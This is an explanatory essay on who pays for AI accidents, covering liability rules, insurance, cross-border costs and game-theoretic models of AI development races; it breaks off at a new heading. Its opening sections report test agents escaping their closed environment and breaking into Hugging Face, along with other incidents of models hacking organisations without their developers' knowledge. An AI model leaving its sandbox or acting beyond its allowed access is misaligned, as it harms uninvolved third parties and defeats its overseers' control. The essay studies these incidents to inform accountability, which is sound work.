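# Who pays for AI accidents: developer liability, insurance and the sharing of costs among nations

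## How an AI accident in one country costs people in others

Liability for AI accidents is the set of legal rules that determine who pays when an AI system causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. It involves tort law (the law of civil wrongs), insurance and international law. International law is relevant because firms in a handful of countries build the most capable systems, while people almost everywhere use them or depend on someone who does. An accident can therefore cause losses in a country that had no say in the decisions that led to it. Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to shift the cost back towards whoever took the risk, including damages paid by developers, compulsory insurance, duties owed between states and a common compensation fund. An accident at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, became a prominent real-world example in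 July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were working as agents, doing long tasks on computers without a person directing each step. During the test they left their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own.

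The damage was modest, but the response took a good deal of work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. Staff found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, and the company's published software was clean. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the matter to law enforcement and analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. The disclosure gives no cost for this work.

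Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported that OpenAI used 3 million GPU hours (hours of running time on specialised AI chips) on its investigation. Three infrastructure experts told her that this computing time was worth between $4 million and $15 million, and she thought about $7 million was a safe guess. Some or all of that may not have been new spending, since OpenAI could have taken the computing time from its existing research budget. OpenAI also tightened its safeguards, which it told Fortune (2026) came at "great cost". It estimated that the changes would add about 20% on average to the computing needed for some parts of training, but denied that they were a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

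As far as the public knows, OpenAI has given Hugging Face only help in kind. The two companies investigated together, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents did and to commit $100 million of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* pointed out that this was neither a lawsuit nor a request for cash. TechSpot reported that OpenAI did not publicly agree to either demand at the time. Delangue spoke of good talks between the companies and ruled out going to court. He told CNN that Hugging Face, with a staff of about 200, had neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight with the largest developers.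 The Russian technology site iXBT carried his remarks in *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026).

TMTPost's *OpenAI与Cathedral Systems达成网络安全合作* reported that in November OpenAI repeated a pledge of $1 billion in subsidised access to its AI over six months. But that subsidy is for cybersecurity defenders in general, and neither company has announced a cash payment for the damage.

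Other parties have sued OpenAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, filed a case in California in September, arguing that responding to the incident had diverted its work and resources. The group wants a court order against further unauthorised access and accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of its decisions (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from what he considers risky conduct, while the company objects that he has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes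 After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, and no court had ruled on his claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Neither case is a claim by Hugging Face for its own costs.

Anthropic also found three real-world incidents when it reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations. CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'* discussed them in August. In *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, McCabe described models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others hacking companies and interfering with government websites without their creators' knowledge. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI itself counted more than 80 cases of lost control during testing (not all of them attacks). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models took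 non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

The Hugging Face case was easier than future cases could be. Both companies are based in the United States, the developer came forward within days, and the victim was an AI company that could analyse the attack with its own tools. Even so, according to the public record, the victim bore the cost of its own repairs.

### Accidents, external costs and the kinds of liability

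An accident differs from misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a system to cause harm. Soumya Awasthi, a fellow of the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, gave an example of misuse in the Hindustan Times. Anthropic had reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used its Claude Code tool to run most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Beijing rejected the attribution. A break-in by a spy's agent may look the same to the company that has to clean up as one by a runaway test agent, but the intent behind them differs. OpenAI wanted its models to attack test targets and had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face.

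LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access knowingly or in wilful blindness, which would make the case closer to misuse than to an accident. Delangue took a milder view in an interview with CBS News (*Transcript*, 2026). He said engineers had built an autonomous system and made some mistakes, and he compared the agents to a dishwasher that someone had loaded with the wrong product. The distinction matters financially because many insurance policies exclude intentional acts.

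An external cost is the part of a loss that falls on people who did not choose the risk. When OpenAI spends millions of dollars investigating its own models, that cost is internal. The days that Hugging Face's staff spent rebuilding machines are an external cost, even if an insurer covers them. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a guide by a London disputes law firm, explains that the attacked business's cyber policy is the natural place to look first for cover, since typical policies cover unauthorised access whether a human or a machine is responsible. If the policy pays, the loss moves from the victim to its insurer, and eventually to everyone who pays premiums. It reaches the developer only if someone then claims against the developer.

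Internalising a cost means making whoever chooses a risk bear its full expected cost, which is the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Some of this happens without any law. Forlini noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its handling of the incident could affect the opening price. But investors lower their valuation of a company by what they expect the accident to cost that company, so they count harm to other people only to the extent that it leads to lost business, regulation or lawsuits.

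Different kinds of lawsuit require victims to prove different things. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so a victim has to show what a careful developer would have done, that this developer did less, and that the lapse caused the loss. Stewarts warns that proving an agent has "gone rogue" will probably not be enough; the claimant would also need to point to reasonable steps that the operator failed to take. The Hugging Face case has some evidence of this kind. OpenAI's technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI chose to publish this, but a victim of a less forthcoming developer might never learn of such signs. Delangue's request for the agents' records addresses this difficulty, since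 he wanted them to show whether a human, the surrounding system or the AI had made the mistake.

Under strict liability, the victim has to show only that the defendant's activity caused the harm, and the defendant pays however careful it was. If strict liability had applied to the attack, Hugging Face would not have needed the warning signs to make its case. A narrower California law of 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, as Lotz reported, but claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

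Under product liability in many legal systems, a victim suing a product's maker must prove a defect, for instance in the design or the warnings, but need not prove carelessness. A defect is hard to prove in a system whose behaviour changes with its setting and whose inner workings nobody can readily inspect. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a London School of Economics paper, sees the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive as partly a response to this difficulty; a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, never became law. Product liability would also be hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. The harm arose in an internal test, and one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a court would first have to decide whether there was a product.

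All of these are duties that a firm owes to its victims under national law. States have separate duties to each other under international law. Suppose a model built in the United States disables a Kenyan hospital's computers. The hospital can try to sue the American firm for damages in a national court. Kenya can bring a complaint against the United States under international law, but only for something the United States itself did or failed to do. The most likely ground is that the United States failed in its duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent activities under its control from seriously harming other states. The firm's carelessness alone would not put the US government in breach. The hospital could win its case while Kenya lost, or the other way round.

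### Who bears the loss

Awasthi's case for common rules starts from the fact that developers can train a system in one country, run it on servers in a second and may cause effects in a third, while anyone can copy an openly released model anywhere. Tran goes further, arguing that cross-border harm is built into how the industry works, so even states with strong regulators stay exposed through shared models, data and infrastructure. Such arguments easily lead to the claim that the costs of AI accidents fall on everyone, wherever the accidents begin, which is attractive because it would give every country a reason to share in prevention. How far the claim holds depends on the size of the accident, and Tran's examples suggest three rough grades.

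The smallest kind of cross-border AI accident causes a traceable loss to one foreign victim. Tran describes a regional mayor in Australia who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear such a case and which country's law they should apply. The harm fell almost entirely on the mayor. Ordinary insurance suits such losses because the victim is easy to identify and the harm is comparatively easy to measure. Tran notes that large insurers have begun testing policies that cover chatbots' false statements.

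Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical advice chatbot on an openly available American model, such as one of Meta's Llama models. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can at least trace the loss to the local firm, though the American developer's responsibility remains unsettled. But hospitals, banks and government offices in dozens of countries may use products built on the same model, and a flaw in it can appear in all of them. This larger, correlated loss would consist of many claims arising at once from a single cause. A country that relies heavily on the model would suffer a great deal, while one that uses a different model may lose almost nothing.

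Losses can also spread through the customers of an attacked company. Stewarts lists lost data, delayed production and interrupted business among the consequences for firms further down the supply chain. Losses could plausibly spread this way from Hugging Face, because developers in other countries download what it hosts. If the agents had altered popular public models, users in many countries might have lost money. Hugging Face found no evidence that they did.

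Only a global catastrophe fully fits the claim. Tran uses the term to mean a harm that no single state could contain or compensate for, such as an AI-enabled military system that starts or escalates a war, or a failure that cascades through critical infrastructure. Experts disagree about how likely such events are and how they would happen. If one happened, people would bear the losses regardless of where the developer was based or whether their own country used the model.

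The argument from shared cost is strongest for accidents that have not occurred. The breaches of 2026 had particular victims, and most of the world paid nothing for them. Tran expects cross-border harms to become more frequent and more severe, which is reasonable given how many products depend on a few models. But the paper bases this on the structure of the industry and on illustrative cases, and does not count harms or measure a trend.

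Countries that suffer the same correlated loss may also recover very differently, because some are better protected. In one country, businesses hold cyber policies, courts can handle a technical claim and lawyers will take the case. In another, few businesses are insured, and a claimant who wins in the local court may still have to pursue a company with no assets there. Tran warns that relying on private insurance can deepen this inequality where insurance markets are undeveloped, and that governments there may be unable to make up for the missing cover. These governments also tend to be less able to audit the systems that their hospitals and ministries import. Delangue thought litigation was beyond the means of a well-known technology company in the developer's own country, and a clinic in a poor country would have far less chance.

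Some harms build up too slowly for anyone to call them accidents while they are happening. Tran's examples include persistent bias in automated decisions, the gradual loss of reliable information and the ecological effects of energy-intensive computing. Because these harms have no clear date and no single victim loses enough to sue, firms and governments both have a reason to leave the problem to others.

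### A ten-billion-dollar example

A developer can make a decision that is sensible for itself but poor for the world. Suppose a firm is about to release a model, and the release has a 1% chance of leading to an accident that costs $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million. The firm would bear 2% of any loss through repairs and lost business, the rest of its home state would bear 18%, and other countries would bear 80%. No law makes the firm pay for anyone else's share.

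| Who is counting | Share of the loss | Loss if the accident happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 2% | $200 million | $2 million |
| The home state, including the firm | 20% | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Other countries | 80% | $8 billion | $80 million |
| The world | 100% | $10 billion | $100 million |

Now suppose that a precaution, perhaps a longer round of testing, would remove the risk completely for $30 million. It would prevent $100 million in expected losses worldwide, a net gain of $70 million. But the firm would be spending $30 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million, so it releases the model without the precaution. Its government could order the precaution, but a government that counts only losses at home would be imposing a cost of $30 million to save $20 million, so it also allows the release. Other countries would gain $80 million from the precaution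 but have no control over the release.

This can happen even if neither the firm nor its government is reckless or mistaken about the risk. The example generously assumes that both know the odds exactly, although Tran argues that nobody can yet put dependable probabilities on many AI risks. It also leaves out any race between developers, which could make a delay cost more than the testing itself.

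If the precaution costs less than $2 million, the firm would buy it out of self-interest. If it costs between $2 million and $20 million, the firm would not, but its government would have reason to require it, and people abroad would receive $80 million of protection without having to ask for it. Between $20 million and $100 million, the precaution is still worth its price to the world as a whole, but the firm's government, which alone has the power to require it, has no selfish reason to do so.

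## Why developers and states choose speed when the danger is shared

The firm in the ten-billion-dollar example had no competitor, and its accident mostly harmed other people. Leading AI developers compete with one another, and the worst accidents researchers describe would harm all of them. One would expect this shared danger to make them more careful. During the Cold War, fear of retaliation gave both nuclear powers a reason not to strike first, and by the same reasoning the prospect of a large enough AI disaster should restrain everyone who might cause one.

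The same fact also allows the opposite reading. If a disaster would hurt a developer no matter who caused it, then slowing down does not remove the danger to that developer and may only let someone else win the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races, and the results support both readings. A small invented game shows where the two readings diverge.

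### A game for two developers

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. (They could also be two states competing for military advantage.) Each chooses to be safe or fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Otherwise, the fast player wins 80% of the time. Only a fast winner can cause a disaster, which happens 10% of the time. The disaster destroys the prize, and each player loses a further amount, D, regardless of who caused it, with nobody paying damages.

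If both players are safe, each expects half the prize, or 50. If both are fast, the winner will be fast, so the chance of disaster is 10%. Each player then expects 45 from the prize (a 50% chance of winning times a 90% chance that the win goes well, times 100), minus an expected loss of 0.1D from disaster.

If only one player is fast, that player wins 80% of the time and keeps the prize in 90% of those wins, which is worth 72 on average. The safe player wins the other 20% of the time, which is worth 20 on average. Disaster happens only in the remaining 10% of the fast player's wins, an 8% chance overall, so each player has an expected loss of 0.08D.

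| A player's choice | If the rival is safe | If the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 20 − 0.08D |
| Fast | 72 − 0.08D | 45 − 0.1D |

Speed is the better choice against a safe rival when 72 − 0.08D is more than 50, or D is below 275. Against a fast rival, speed is the better choice when 45 − 0.1D is more than 20 − 0.08D, or D is below 1,250.

When D is below 275, speed is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. Both players race and do worse than if both had been safe, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If D is 200, each expects 25 instead of 50.

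When D is between 275 and 1,250, each player's best choice depends on what the rival does. Suppose D is 600. If both are safe, each expects 50, and a player who sped up alone would expect only 24. If both are fast, each expects to lose 15, but a player who slowed down alone would expect to lose 28. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone, so two sensible players can end up in a race that each expects to lose money on.

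Above 1,250, being safe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the hopeful reading holds without any need for trust.

The two thresholds are far apart because a player's own caution prevents much less danger when the rival is already fast. Speeding up raises the chance of disaster from zero to 8% against a safe rival, but only from 8% to 10% against a fast one. A player racing a fast rival can therefore remove only 2 percentage points of risk by slowing down, so the disaster has to be enormous for that reduction to outweigh the lower odds of winning.

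In the middle range, being safe is worthwhile for a player only if it is confident enough that its rival will be safe too. When D is 300, it must think this at least 90% likely, but when D is 600, one chance in three is enough. A worse disaster therefore makes cooperation easier in this game, though a race is still possible.

D includes only a player's own losses. Suppose the disaster costs the world 10,000 and each developer bears 2% of that. D is then 200, so both race, although almost everyone else would want them to stop. A rule that made the player who caused the disaster pay for it would raise that player's D.

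### Races in which the danger fails to restrain

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first modelled the problem mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its level of safety and otherwise ends in disaster. A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

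How much a team values a rival's success depends on the enmity between them. With no enmity, it values a rival's success as much as its own. At full enmity, the highest level in the model, a rival's success is worth 0 to the team, the same as a disaster, so the team has no reason to fear a disaster more than losing.

In this model, two teams with full enmity face a 50% chance of disaster if neither knows how capable either team is and the spread of possible capabilities equals the full range of safety choices. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity between the two teams eliminates the danger, because losing is no longer bad enough to justify skimping on precautions. The risk also falls when skill matters more than haste, since a team then gains little by being less careful.

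Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that even a disaster far worse than defeat would not slow the race. In this model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Whoever deploys first pays the cost of the investment, I, and takes a benefit, V, if the system is safe. The other state gets almost nothing. If the system is unsafe, both lose D. Writing p for the chance that it is safe, and leaving the second state nothing at all, the payoffs are:

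- deploying first: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- coming second: −(1 − p)D

The same expected loss appears in both lines, so a state that compares them prefers to be first whenever pV is greater than I, regardless of D.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, building it costs 40, and D, the harm from a disaster, is 1,000. A state would rather deploy first than come second if the benefit exceeds 50, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the benefit exceeds 300. Tan calls the range between 50 and 300 the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys while expecting to end up worse off. Doubling D to 2,000 raises the upper threshold to 550 but leaves the lower one at 50, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring any state from deploying.

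Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire can survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In the AGI race, a state that waits still suffers if its rival deploys an unsafe system.

The result is worse if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Deploying first then seems to reduce the risk by keeping the technology away from a less careful state. With D at 1,000, a state that gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's a 60% chance sees an extra benefit of 200 in going first. This benefit grows with D, so a state that fears a worse disaster has more reason to hurry.

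The algebra is correct, and D does cancel, but the model compares only being first with being second when somebody is bound to deploy. It leaves out the possibility that both states wait, in which case D would count in full. Tan accepts that the model describes a race already under way and assumes that the rival will accelerate. He contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American research organisation, who considered the choice before a race begins. They found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

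The invented game can reproduce Tan's result with one change. Suppose slowing down against a fast rival left the chance of disaster at 10% instead of lowering it to 8%. The player's expected loss from disaster would then be the same whether or not it slowed down, so no value of D would be large enough to make it slow down alone. But two safe players would still have a good reason to stay safe if D were large enough.

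### Races in which caution can hold

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a game much like the invented one. Two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant work. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses and still wins never causes one. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of the prize.

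Their formulas again give two thresholds. In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, where small advantages matter a lot, each state would honour a joint pause if the harm from a catastrophe exceeded about 1.6 times the value of the prize. Each would pause even against a racing rival if the harm exceeded about 8.9 times that value. The corresponding figures in the invented game are 2.75 and 12.5. When the outcome depends more on luck, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's odds less.

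An unequal race can go wrong in a different way, because the stronger state's caution can give a less careful rival an opening. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both moved at the same speed. By the same formulas, it would pause whatever its rival did once the loss from a catastrophe reached about 1.4 times the value of the prize. The weaker state would keep racing until the loss reached about 3.6 times that value, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

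Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see a loss of control as costly, which would move the world towards a stable pause. They cite a 2023 letter with more than 30,000 signatories calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls, and the declaration signed by 28 countries at that year's Bletchley Park summit. This is evidence of concern, but the thresholds for a stable pause depend on how the cost compares with the prize, and governments may think the prize has grown too. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

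Both the invented game and Roussel's let each player choose only once, whereas real developers can speed up, slow down and watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that set their speed continuously. A safety threshold, which represents things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady pace, more slowly than the firms can advance at top speed. While the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. If it goes above, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens.

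They find three ranges of risk. When risk is low, the firms race, and neither would stick to a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety. When risk is high, a cautious strategy is an equilibrium, and racing at full speed forever no longer is. In between, either equilibrium is possible. Under the cautious strategy, the leading firm can pause until its rival catches up, and then both advance no faster than safety does.

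The middle range exists because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. A firm that slows alone gives up growth in its own profits and also loses business to its rival, but if both slow down, neither loses business to the other. In one worked example from this range, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The firm's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a profit-maximising firm would still reject the slowdown.

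If AI capabilities are already far beyond the safety threshold, the leading firm would rather race on than follow Fudenberg and Koh's cautious strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth with the danger still present. An agreement that would have held early in the race may therefore fail later.

These papers disagree mainly about how much a careful player can reduce the danger. In Tan's model, the follower cannot reduce it at all, so the size of the danger makes no difference to its choice. In Roussel's game, a state that pauses lowers the risk because it sometimes still wins, and does so safely. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do more, because its slowdown can persuade the other firm to slow down as well. How bad the players think losing would be matters almost as much. The fiercest rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' model consider defeat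 as bad as disaster, whereas Roussel's states may consider disaster many times worse. None of the papers measures these quantities, and a reader who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as disaster will reach a different answer from the same equations than one who thinks disaster would be far worse.

### What rivals can see

Rivals can slow down together only if each knows what the other is doing. The models seem to contradict each other here too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about capabilities usually raises the risk. Two hostile teams face a 50% chance of disaster when they know nobody's capability, not even their own, and a 67% chance when they know everybody's. A leading team that knows a competitor is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and because each team chooses only once, none can reward another for holding back.

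When firms can respond to each other, being able to see whether a rival has stopped helps them end a dangerous race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that can each permanently stop development. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

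Trust matters as well as information. In a version of the game where both firms would stop immediately if each could count on the other, each may still suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If they think this too likely, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, small improvements in monitoring can prevent an early stop, because a firm that expects prompt news of its rival's decision is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first, but much faster monitoring makes an early stop possible again.

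Developers can also hide progress by keeping their best models inside the company. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm that breaks an agreement can use the delay to build a lead that the rival cannot undo after finding out. At moderate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as the independent group METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

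### How much of the haste comes from the contest

A developer that ignored the harm to its competitors would move too fast even if there were no prize for being first. Gan (2026) tries to separate this effect from the effect of competition for the prize in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three AI laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that reaches the end of this period sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any laboratory wipes out all three.

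Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the total danger before one of three competing laboratories will accept the delay. If one rule bound all three, 0.25% would be enough, since waiting would only delay their profits. A laboratory that counts only its own third of the danger needs another 0.5%. Fear of losing the prize to a rival adds 7.5%, which is most of the total of about 8.3%.

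The racing laboratories get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule stretches it to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If the contest is removed but each laboratory still counts only its share of the danger, the chance is 12%. If the contest remains but each laboratory counts all the danger that its own research adds, the chance is 33%. The two problems reinforce each other, so the contest's contribution depends on which problem Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule.

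These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at that pace. The contest's large role at the margin is largely a result of that choice. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the contest explains about 44% of the gap. The common rule also serves only the three laboratories, because the model leaves out consumers and any losses beyond the laboratories' own. People outside the laboratories might want an even slower pace.

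Gan's model also suggests that one careful laboratory can do little alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the world gets only part of the safety that the rule would bring. In the model, raising the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% at every laboratory lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, but the laboratories respond by putting more computing power into the race, which cancels some of the benefit.

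### What developers have said and signed

Some of what developers say matches the middle range of the games, where each player wants to slow down if the others do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh take these answers as a sign that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals do.

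That reading is plausible, but executives stuck in a prisoner's dilemma could just as easily give the same answers, so a stated wish for a joint pause doesn't show whether a company would keep to one. In the invented game, both players prefer joint caution at every value of D. A player with D at 200 could sincerely say so, since joint caution is worth 50 and the race only 25, but it would still speed up as soon as its rival slowed, because that would be worth 56.

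In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies also signed a statement urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Support from people inside the industry is significant because they stand to gain from its growth. But a slower pace can also benefit the leading companies, and critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits.

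Developers can also cite safety as their reason for joining the race. According to Tan, Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Musk presented xAI as a corrective to rivals he considered misaligned. These arguments fit Tan's account, in which each developer trusts itself more than the others. They may also be true in a particular case, but the model cannot be used to determine whether they are.

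The evidence from developers' conduct is mixed. Tan cites OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its team working on the safety of superintelligent AI, though one company's reorganisation could have several causes. The costlier safeguards that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face attack suggest it was willing to give up some speed even without a rule binding its competitors. In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used this announcement to argue that stopping unilaterally would give China an enormous advantage.

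Tan also predicts that a limited disaster, sometimes called a warning shot, will not slow the race unless it leads governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose. The Hugging Face attack is a weak test of this, as it did far less damage than Tan's examples, such as an AI system that cuts off power to hospitals. Two months later, on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which fits the prediction. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop. The audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety work, but each company would gain as much as before from getting ahead.

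## The case for making developers pay damages

Damages would reduce what a company gains by getting ahead, because a developer whose system hurt someone would have to give up part of that gain. The White House accord left the gain unchanged. In the invented game for two developers, a disaster hurts both players whoever causes it, so fear of disaster restrains each of them only weakly. Only the player whose system did the harm would pay damages. With D at 200, being fast is worth 6 more than being safe if the rival is safe, and 21 more if the rival is fast. If being fast also meant expected damages of more than 21, about a fifth of the prize, each player would do better to be safe whatever the other did.

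Much of the case for making developers pay damages comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that the threat of lawsuits could make developers more cautious, but that American law is badly suited to this because most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which nobody could pay compensation. Days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, he applied the argument to it in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* (2026). He wanted strict liability for companies that build the most capable models, compulsory insurance, and extra damages that reflect the risk of harm too large to pay for. In October, he called for three changes to make AI companies responsible for catastrophic risks and for how their systems behave,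 in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

A regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree widely about that. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that a damages rule doesn't require them to agree. Developers pay only if their systems cause harm, and the amount depends on the harm. Developers also know more than regulators about how to make their own systems safer, and damages let them choose the method. Damages give developers a reason to protect strangers, who, unlike customers, can't put pressure on them by taking their business elsewhere.

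Lawsuits work best when victims can tell who harmed them. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil contrasts AI with climate change, where nobody can trace a particular loss to one company's emissions. The 2026 incidents only partly support his argument. Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs whose model had attacked it. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* reports that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not know about it until Anthropic called them months later. These victims learned who was responsible because the developers came forward, and developers have less reason to do so if they expect to pay large damages.

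### How each rule affects a developer's choices

Suppose a developer can prepare each new model in one of three ways. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Standard testing | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Standard testing and a new containment method | 18 | 8 | 26 |

The containment method is worth adopting because it costs an extra $8 million and prevents $12 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for its precautions and any remaining harm, so its expected cost is the total in the last column. It therefore chooses the containment method, which has the lowest total.

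Under negligence, the choice depends on what a court would consider reasonable care. If the court expects only standard testing, a developer that spends $10 million on it owes nothing for the remaining $20 million of expected harm. The developer would therefore save no money by spending another $8 million.

Weil expects courts to ask narrow questions about AI accidents. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It does not usually ask whether the trip was worth the danger to others, or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil thinks a court would similarly check whether an AI company had used well-established safety methods, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all when nobody knew how to control it reliably.

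Now suppose the court knows about the containment method and requires it. The developer then takes the same care under either rule, but under negligence it may still release too many models. Say it could release three models, which would earn $100 million, $40 million and $20 million before the cost of precautions. Under negligence, the developer spends $18 million on precautions for the least profitable model and keeps $2 million. Other people bear $8 million of expected harm, so the world is $6 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would pay that $8 million too, so it would release only the other two models.

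Under a negligence rule, developers don't pay for harm that occurs despite reasonable care, even if the court sets the standard of care perfectly. This is a serious gap for frontier AI, where the most important decision may be whether to train or release a model at all.

Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence liability for companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. He calls negligence the common law's most general and flexible cause of action. That flexibility would let courts demand more care as safety methods improve, but a careful developer would still not pay for harm that occurred despite its care. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that harm too, but a developer that pays for all the harm its model does and collects only part of the benefit may hold back a model worth releasing.

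### Where American law stands

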